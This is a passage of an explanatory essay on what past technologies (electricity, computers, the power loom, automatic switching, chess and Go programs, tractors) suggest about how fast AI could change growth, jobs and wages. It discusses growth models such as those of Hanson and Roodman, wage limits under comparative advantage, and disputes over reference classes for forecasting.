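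The productivity surge came as the electric share passed 50%, and David shows algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after that point. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the number of firms switching each year is highest around the middle. Average costs have already fallen by then, so the percentage saving peaks slightly later.

Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to choose workers carefully and keep them. The assembly line was also spreading, and salaried managers were taking over the coordination of large companies. David and Wright find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more. This supports their account,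 but those industries may also have been modernizing in other ways. David and Wright describe the 1920s as a time when several developments coincided, so the forty years from the first power stations to the surge can't be explained only by the time it took to absorb one invention.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In a book review in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown much more slowly since the 1970s than in the postwar boom. Economists soon called this the productivity paradox.

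David describes how offices could absorb a computer without producing much more. Someone writing a business letter now had to think about formats, file storage and backup copies, and somebody else had to keep the machines working. Many companies used personal computers as little more than screens for an older central computer, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn old shafts. Some benefits were also left out of the statistics. For example, letting airline customers book by telephone at any hour was useful to them but did not raise measured output.

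Industry data fit the idea that measurement was part of the problem. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, labor productivity grew 5.7% a year between 1990 and 1996 in the manufacturing industries that used computers heavily, and 2.6% in the rest. Service industries bought most of the computers and showed no such clear gain, but their output is much harder to measure.

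Then national productivity growth rose too. Crafts reports growth-accounting figures for American business outside farming, again in percentage points a year.

| Period | Labor productivity growth | Contribution of computers, software and telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

Between the last two periods, the contribution of these technologies rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than overall productivity growth did. Even before 1990, they were contributing more each year than steam did at its peak. Part of this difference comes from the American practice of counting a faster computer as more capital, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for only about 0.2 points. Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much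 so soon.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a general explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that buys a new technology also has to redesign its work, train people and build new software and databases. This creates valuable assets, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they use the unrecorded assets in production.

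A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganize the firm around a new technology. If their work is valued at the output lost, it is worth $1 million a year. From year 3, all 100 make goods again, and each produces 5% more than before.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of reorganization | True output | Measured output per worker |
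|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | – | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.5 million | – | $10.5 million | $105,000 |

A statistician who counts only goods sees productivity fall by 10% and then jump by almost 17% in year 3, although it actually stayed flat and then rose by 5%. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure.

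The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a dip in productivity is poor evidence that a boom is coming. If the reorganization had failed, years 1 and 2 would have looked the same, and the firm would have returned to $100,000 in year 3. David was cautiously optimistic about computers, but he also warned that firms can spend heavily on approaches that fail and that the later gains are not guaranteed.

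### Technologies now arrive sooner

These three histories come from two countries, both among the richest of their day. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, averaging over a century for steamships and motor ships but less than twenty years for personal computers and mobile phones.

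Some of this shortening may come from the data's cutoff date. If the records stop in 2003, a technology invented in 1973 can't have a recorded lag of more than thirty years, however slowly the last countries take it up. But the difference between ships and phones is too large for the cutoff to explain all of it.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes between when a technology reaches a country and how intensively people there eventually use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling behind in how intensively they use them. Similarly, the electric motor had reached American factories by 1899, but hardly anyone had rebuilt a factory around it.

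### How far the record applies to AI

Electrification provides the best case for expecting AI to follow the same course. A firm that gives every employee a chatbot and changes nothing else has done roughly what the mill owner did when he replaced his steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains probably require changes to who does what, which checks are necessary and how customers pay. David thinks they also require new skills, laws and habits of mind, and that such changes typically take decades. Trust also takes time to earn. A hospital, for example, has to wait to find out whether patients live longer when software chooses their treatment.

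AI has a large advantage over electricity because most of the equipment it needs is already in place. A factory owner needed motors, wiring and often a new building, while an office worker can reach an AI system through a browser. AI is also getting cheaper far more quickly than electricity did. David reports that the real price of electric power fell by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, its fastest decline in the period he covers. At that rate, a price takes about 22 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls to a tenth in one year.

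AI's falling price matters less than it seems to. Critics of David made the same argument about computers, saying their prices were falling much faster than electricity's ever had. He replied that the pace of adoption depended on how hard it was to change everything around the technology. The mill owner's coal bill supports this, since free power saves only 3% when power is 3% of costs. Cheap AI may change little if the obstacle is a partner's veto or a licensing rule. But it could matter a great deal where cost is the obstacle, for instance in work that nobody could previously afford to have done.

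The shorter adoption lags are better evidence for a fast shift, although they mostly measure how soon a technology arrives. New firms may matter more. The factories that gained most from electricity were often those designed around it, and a company founded today has no old routines to protect. How fast AI spreads through an industry may then depend on how easily newcomers can enter it and take customers from established firms, which is much easier in software than in medicine.

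The most serious objection to the analogy is that AI might do part of the reorganizing. A capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, rewrite the procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory or teach anyone to work in it. This cognitive work makes up much of the hidden investment in the J-curve, so if AI did most of it, the dip could be shorter and shallower. Other parts of a reorganization, such as getting a regulator's approval or persuading managers to give up their departments, would still happen at a human pace. Nobody can tell from the history of the dynamo how much of the reorganizing AI could speed up.

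The record of steam, electricity and computers can't show how quickly cognitive work will shift to AI. Economists call these technologies general-purpose because they eventually changed the whole economy, so the sample has only three cases and leaves out every promising invention that didn't. David found that the relative use of computers and of factory motors grew at almost the same rate in comparable periods, about 26% a year, but he warned that this kind of match is probably a coincidence.

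A more fundamental difference is that earlier technologies could do little of the research needed to improve them. Steam engines stayed inefficient for decades because people had to work out the physics and learn to build boilers, and the engines couldn't help with either. Electric motors couldn't do research either. Computers sped up calculation and design, but people still had to choose the questions and interpret the answers. In every case the technology improved only as fast as human engineers could improve it. If AI systems can do a large part of the research that improves AI, the delays caused by slow invention could shrink, even if factories, courts and hospitals take as long as ever to reorganize. The historical record contains no example of this, so it can't settle whether it will happen.

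## How farming and industry changed the speed of growth

At its peak, steam power added less than half a percentage point a year to the growth of British labor productivity. The broader shifts to farming and then to industry had a far larger effect. Before farming, the human economy probably took about a quarter of a million years to double. Farming cut that to about 900 years, and industry has cut it to about 20. These two shifts are the main historical evidence that a transition can change the rate of growth itself, and people who expect AI to transform the economy within years usually cite them as precedent.

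### A series of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000), he fitted three modes to estimates of world output over two million years. He added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, for comparison.

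| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

On Hanson's interpretation, a new mode of growth starts as a small sector inside the old economy and keeps growing at its own pace until it makes up most of the whole. Science may have been such a sector, since the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't begin sooner.

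Hanson estimates the speed of a next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the earlier ratios of 246, 152 and 144 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson gives 2.1 for the middle figure, presumably because he did not round the ratios. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, so it would soon reach some physical limit.

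These figures look more precise than they are. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four modes, which matched the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, industry doubles every 15 years, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the four-mode version forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version forecast 22-fold. His dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on which version he uses and what he counts.

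Recent growth also casts doubt on the estimate of 6.3 years for industry's doubling time. Under the preferred fit, growth in 2020 should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. If industry's true doubling time is about 19 years, the same method still gives a next doubling time of only one to five months.

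In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson gives a current doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. He infers that the economy might soon double every "week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a range of three weeks to three months. His range fits the older doubling time of 6.3 years better.

### Growth that feeds on itself

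Hanson's modes describe the speed-ups without fully explaining them. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an explanation in which growth accelerates continuously. First, more people have more ideas, and inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Second, for most of history better technology increased the population rather than income per person. A better plow let families feed more children, and the population grew until income per person was back near subsistence.

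Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. Kremer's figures follow this pattern roughly until the 1960s.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
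| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The table leaves out some bad periods, such as the fourteenth century, when the Black Death reduced the population. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another and so could not share ideas. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth, as the theory implies.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to world output since 10,000 BC. The core of his model is one equation:

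$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate, $y$ is output, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If $B$ is zero, growth is steady. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, because $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$, and the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

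*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account for general readers, gives a simple example of why this happens. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at its first level, output would have only doubled each generation.

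Accelerating growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. If one doubling takes 100 years and $B$ is 0.55, the next takes 68 years, then 47, then 32. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 315 years. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks such as plagues and lucky inventions, gives a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

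Output can't be infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world at some point before then. It assumes, for instance, that inventions spread instantly, though people take time to adopt them. It also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output shot upward and then collapsed. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow or shrink dramatically, and doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast.

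An earlier example supports that caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They seem to have chosen the exact day as a joke. But annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### How much of the record is real

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found most of the premodern data behind the long-run figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

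The output figures are even less direct. Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, explains in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014) that he combined population estimates with largely Malthusian estimates of income per person. He assumed that extra output mostly supported a larger population. Kremer's theory rests on the same assumption, so a good match between the theory and these figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

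Small errors in population estimates can also make a slowdown look like acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by about 0.061% a year from then until 1500, when it reached 425 million. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%.

Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he accepted the doubts about the data for AD 1 to 1500 but not the conclusion. Discarding those data removes some evidence for continuous acceleration, but also some of the main evidence against it. The data since 1500 are better and show growth speeding up over several centuries, a pattern that does not fit well with three modes of steady growth.

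Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to size (a $B$ of 1), and that any value above zero still leads to infinity. But Roodman's own results give Garfinkel some support. For 1820, 1870 and 1913, he fitted his model only to data from before that date, and each time actual output was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

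If growth comes in episodes, a forecast of the next one rests on two transitions, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as a mode. These are far too few to establish the size of a typical speed-up, and they can't show that another is coming. In the final version of his paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, acknowledges that growth modes have no strong reason to follow a regular pattern. He still thinks a series of modes would make another acceleration plausible, though his case would be somewhat weaker than if growth had accelerated continuously.

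For nearly all of history, growth was much slower than 2 or 3% a year, which is good evidence that this rate is not a law of nature. But we can infer little from the historical record about when growth might speed up again or how fast it would become.

### Richer people had fewer children

In the twentieth century the feedback loop weakened, because more output no longer led to a proportional increase in people, and therefore in inventors. Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose, and people with higher incomes had fewer children. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

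Growth in the richest countries had been fairly steady for longer than that. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. AI Impacts finds in *Historical economic growth trends* that world growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-run trend. World growth since 1990 has also been lower than Roodman's model implies.

Roodman answers that economists have no simple theory of why growth should stay constant. The standard models produce steady growth because they assume technology improves at a steady rate, so the last two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration. He also finds that growth can accelerate even while new ideas become harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more looking for them.

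The fall in birth rates has a known cause that is still operating, so it isn't just a random dip. Anyone who expects growth to accelerate again needs to explain what would replace a growing population.

### Whether machines could restart the loop

The usual answer is AI. If machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output can again expand the workforce, in effect, because firms can spend their profits on more computers. Richer parents may stop at two children, but nothing similar limits how many copies of a program a company runs. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes the resulting loop as more capital producing more output, which pays for more capital.

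Hanson's 2008 article argues that machines able to replace human labor could transform growth, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Farming, energy, transportation and most other sectors are each too small a part of a rich economy for a large improvement in one of them to have that effect. Factories could also produce machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise and educate people, which Hanson thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so these workers would keep getting cheaper. A growing economy would then spend more on improving computers, and their cost would fall even faster.

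Hanson expected the machines to be copies of human brains, made by scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. These copies would reach human ability at most tasks at about the same time, so machines would take over a huge number of jobs at once. Current AI systems developed differently, and their abilities are much less even. If AI takes over a few kinds of work at a time, growth may rise more gradually than Hanson imagined, even if it ends up just as high.

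The comparison with Kremer's loop also holds only if AI systems produce new ideas, as people did, and not just more of the same goods. Whether the loop would then accelerate depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much work still needs people, and economic models differ on both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that some of the most dramatic results depend on returns not diminishing at all.

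### How long the earlier transitions took

According to Hanson, the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred. People who argue that the shift to AI will be gradual can cite the fact that both changes took longer than a human life, while those who argue that it will be rapid can cite the fact that each took less time than the old economy needed to double once.

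Rough estimates based on these past transitions vary too widely to settle how long the next one will take. If the change to farming took 3,000 years and the change to industry took 300, the first lasted about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time and the second lasted a third of the farming economy's. Applying those shares to an economy that doubles every 20 years gives a transition of between three months and seven years. But the change to industry also took about a tenth as long as the change to farming. If the next transition is again ten times shorter, it will take about 30 years, close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

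## What happened to displaced workers, horses and human experts

Growth rates are averages, so they don't show what happens to the people whose work a machine takes over. In several well-documented cases, employment rose after a machine took over one part of a job, because the rest of the job became more valuable. Another machine later took over the rest, so the earlier rise in employment was a very poor guide to what followed.

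### The handloom weavers

In the early eighteenth century, it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795, it took 300. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe what followed. Somebody had to weave all the cheap yarn into cloth, and people still did that by hand, mostly at home. The number of British handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to about 240,000 in 1820. At the height of this "golden age", they earned two or three times as much as a laborer, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. (Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates their income from the prices of yarn and cloth.)

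Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed, from about 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory workers earned about 120 in both 1806 and 1820. Job counts alone would not have shown the weavers' losses, because there were still at least 200,000 of them in the early 1830s.

The historian David Landes thought that many weavers stayed because they valued their independence more than the better pay in the factories. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but also find that there was little other work. Mills had already mechanized much of the spinning. Cotton factories employed about 120,000 people in total around 1820, half the number of weavers. The mills mostly hired women to run the power looms, at lower pay.

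The weavers also had little political power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819 troops in Manchester attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform. That year David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he added a chapter to his main work warning that machinery could "render the population redundant". Knowable Magazine quotes this passage in an article on AI and jobs.

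But the power loom can't explain the whole collapse. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Each was about as fast as a good hand weaver, so even with longer factory hours they did the work of perhaps 25,000 weavers, a tenth of the total. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so overcrowding and the end of the wartime boom probably caused much of the early decline. If AI pushes people out of several cognitive professions at once, they may likewise crowd into the remaining ones and drive down pay there before AI can do that work.

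Hand weavers' high pay also helped bring in the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Allen calculates that it was still worth using, together with a machine that prepared the yarn, because it saved expensive labor. If weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be profitable, and engineers did not reach that speed until 1822. In Ulster, where wages were low, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only minor changes to weave it. Mills there mechanized after the Famine, when wages rose.

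So a machine can displace well-paid workers while its work is still worse than theirs. AI may likewise compete with expensive experts before it can match them, at least where customers can tolerate or catch its mistakes. Customers would find mistakes in a contract harder to catch than flaws in a piece of calico.

Optimists about AI often cite the textile industry. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI* points out that machines made cloth cheaper, that more people could afford it, and that the industry eventually employed far more people than before. All of this can be true even though a generation of weavers lost most of their income during the same century. The earlier mechanization of spinning also hurt some workers. Many former spinners became weavers, but Allen argues that most of the new weaving jobs went to men, while women in farming villages lost their earnings from spinning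 without finding a replacement.

### Whether wages stood still while output grew

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, makes a similar claim about British workers as a whole, not just weavers. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

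Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New technology made machines and factories more valuable, so their owners' share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. The owners saved and invested part of this income. By about mid-century, investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He finds that output per worker rose 39% by Allen's method, and almost the same amount with newer data. The rise in wages is even less certain. The increase is 18% using Allen's preferred price index, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35% and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause in wage growth. Allen considers Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts doesn't prefer them either.

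Crafts's main objection is that labor's share of income should be measured by comparing wages with the prices of what workers produced, rather than the prices of what they bought, which show how well they lived. British factories were making cotton goods much more cheaply, so a wage that bought hardly any more bread could be worth much more cloth. Measured this way, labor's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. Profits still took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners.

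Crafts also thinks wages did fairly well given that the population was growing by more than 1% a year. He estimates that under earlier economic conditions, such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820.

Even by Clark's estimate, wages grew by only about 0.6% a year. But Crafts attributes this to slow productivity growth rather than owners' greed or luck, and he says economists who want a precedent for rapid automation should look elsewhere. In October 2026, the Indian news agency IANS reported on an article warning that AI could bring a new Engels' pause, with India's outsourcing and customer-support firms among the most exposed. Such warnings usually rely on Allen's account of the original pause without mentioning that it is disputed.

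Allen's version may also be too reassuring about AI. In his model, wages recover because machines need people to run them, so more machines per worker make each worker more productive. If AI can do the whole job, more investment in it may not raise anybody's wage. According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers are more likely to benefit if AI creates new tasks for them, and that they also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

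### Human computers and telephone operators

Two clerical occupations are closer to the work that AI is taking over. Before electronic computers, scientists and armies employed people, called computers, to do arithmetic. David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes a project in New York that employed as many as 450 of them to calculate mathematical tables. During the Second World War, the US Army hired women to calculate the paths of shells. Calculating a single path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator, but 30 seconds on ENIAC, the electronic computer the Army unveiled in 1946.

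Cheap calculation led to far more calculation, but machines did nearly all of it, and the occupation of human computer had practically disappeared by the 1970s. Some of these workers did well. Six of the Army's human computers became ENIAC's first programmers, and Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers at what became NASA, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her staff. They could move up because the new machines needed detailed instructions that only people could write. AI systems now write programs too, so today's programmers would need a different kind of work to move up to.

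James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young women in the early twentieth century. Inventors had developed automatic switching by about 1890, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began using it on a large scale only around 1919. It had converted more than half the network by 1940 and finished in 1978. In other work, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T had to adapt the rest of its business first, because the switchboard was connected with nearly everything else the company did. Even then, the machines were at first profitable only in large markets.

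The loss of these jobs did not reduce overall employment among young women who entered the labor market later, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Women who were already operators were more likely, ten years after their city switched, to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working. The national change took decades, but in a small city it could happen overnight. The shift to AI may likewise be gradual across a profession but sudden in a particular office. AI can now do secretarial work, which absorbed many of the women who would once have become operators.

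### Chess and Go after the machines won

Machines have already surpassed the best human experts at chess and Go, which are purely cognitive tasks. Chess programs were playing in amateur tournaments in 1967, and about thirty years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Progress in Go was much faster at the end. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

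People remained useful in chess for some years after Deep Blue. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in each position. In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kevin Kelly reports that human-machine teams still won more games than unaided programs at a tournament in 2014. Nobody has established exactly when the advantage ended, but by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best program was usually making a mistake. The teams therefore stayed ahead for about ten to twenty years, while in Go there was hardly any such period.

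Professionals working with AI may stay ahead of AI alone for a long time, but how well they perform together now is weak evidence of how long that advantage will last. Machines that win nearly every game can also have strange weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a trick that another program had discovered. Outside games, people may stay useful for finding such failures well after AI performs better on average.

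Professional play survived, and champions still compete for large prizes. Players now use programs to prepare. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. But Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2016, retired three years later and said that even the best human could no longer be the best Go player.

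Chess fans pay to watch people compete, and hardly anyone needs a grandmaster to find the best move. Patients want the right diagnosis and companies want accurate tax returns, so they don't have the same reason to insist on a person. Some teachers, performers and politicians may be more like chess players, though very few people make a living from chess.

### How far people resemble horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then eliminated it, and he expected the role of people in production to shrink in the same way. According to Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in Britain grew for a century alongside machines and peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the spread of steam. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still pulled carts over short distances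 and plowed fields. Then the internal combustion engine took over those jobs too, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses.

Economists usually object that people will have a comparative advantage in something. This means that it can be worth giving people work even if machines are better at everything, because a machine that does one task can't spend the same time on another. Suppose that an AI system and a person can each do two kinds of work:

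| | Analyses per hour | Interviews per hour | Analyses given up for each interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both interviews and analyses, but its advantage is smaller in interviews. If a person spends an hour on two interviews, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can do ten more analyses. Hiring the person therefore increases output.

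The wage is another matter. No employer will pay more for the person's hour than for the six minutes of AI time it saves. If the AI costs \$200 an hour, the person can earn up to \$20. If the cost falls to \$2, the limit is 20 cents, although the person still has the same comparative advantage in interviews. In general,

$$w \le c\,\frac{h}{a},$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $c$ is the hourly cost of the AI, and $h$ and $a$ are how much the person and the AI produce per hour at the task where the person does relatively best. If the cost of AI work fell tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it has for a given ability, the drop from \$200 to \$2 would take two years.

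The blogger and economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages could stay high because computing power will remain scarce. If AI has extremely valuable things to do, computing time stays expensive, and so does the human time that can replace it. The argument about the price of computing is sound, but it depends on demand for computing growing faster than supply. Very cheap goods would also help, since even a wage of 20 cents might buy a lot. But food and housing need land and energy, and data centers compete for both. Horses also had a comparative advantage. As Clark points out, there was always a wage at which they could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

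The limit on wages disappears for work in which customers insist on a person, since no amount of AI time can replace it. Unlike horses, people can also own capital and vote, however productive they are. Those who own enough capital could live well without wages, and voters could choose to share out the income from AI. But many people own very little, and votes protect them only while governments respond to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues warn may not last. The handloom weavers had neither property nor votes, so in this respect they were closer to horses than most workers in democracies are today.

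### What the choice of comparison decides

The cases differ most in what the displaced could do next.

| Case | Work that machines took over | How long it took | Other work for the displaced | Who stayed in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Weaving cotton | About 40 years from 1803 | Little before the 1820s | Mill owners and a Parliament few could vote for |
| Horses | Pulling and carrying | Several decades from 1901 | None | People |
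| Human computers | Arithmetic | About 25 years from 1946 | Programming, for some | The people who set the problems |
| Telephone operators | Connecting calls | About 60 years from 1919 | Plenty for newcomers, worse jobs for many operators | AT&T |
| Chess players | Finding the best move | 10 to 20 years from 1997, including the team period | They kept their own | Players and federations |
| Go players | Finding the best move | About 2 years from 2015 | They kept their own | Players and federations |

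In every case people stayed in control, though often not the people who lost the work. None of these machines could have helped manage a mill or a telephone company, so these cases don't show what happens when machines can also do the work of managers and officials.

A forecaster who relies on history has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases on which to base the forecast. Suppose the question is how many years after GPT-4's release in 2023 machines will do half the tasks of a profession such as accounting. The dates below are rough, and beating a Go champion is only loosely comparable to doing half of a profession's tasks.

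| Past case | Period measured | Years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | First win over a professional to win over the top player | 2 | 2025 |
| Telephone operators | AT&T's first large conversions to half the network | 20 | 2043 |
| Handloom weavers | First practical power loom to about half the cloth | 30 | 2053 |
| Telephone operators | Invention of automatic switching to half the network | 50 | 2073 |

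(The figure for weaving assumes that the 100,000 or so power looms of 1833 each produced about twice as much as a hand weaver.)

The two rows for telephone operators describe the same machines and the same company, but their forecasts are thirty years apart because one starts from the invention of automatic switching and the other from AT&T's decision to use it. People disagree about which of those events the release of GPT-4 more closely resembles. The forecast based on Go has already failed for most professions, though it may have been nearly right for programmers at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

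The list of cases is also biased, because people remember occupations that machines replaced and forget those that survived. James Bessen found that American banks had installed about 400,000 cash machines by 2010 and still employed slightly more tellers than in 1980, because branches had become cheaper to run. But the number of tellers has since fallen by about a third, as customers have moved to banking by phone.

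Brianna Rosen, who directs a program on technology policy at Oxford, thinks that earlier technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI, and that the familiar analogies give people a false sense of security (Cybernews, *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, October 2026). People who believe they have handled this before may not prepare for what is new, such as systems that don't reliably follow human intentions. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), published the following month by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view. It calls history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented and a reminder that technology makes lives better.

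The handloom weavers' history offers some support for both positions. British workers eventually became much richer, as Schlott's view would suggest. But Ricardo's first opinion of machinery illustrates Rosen's false security, since he had watched displaced spinners find work as weavers and expected the next machine to be equally harmless.

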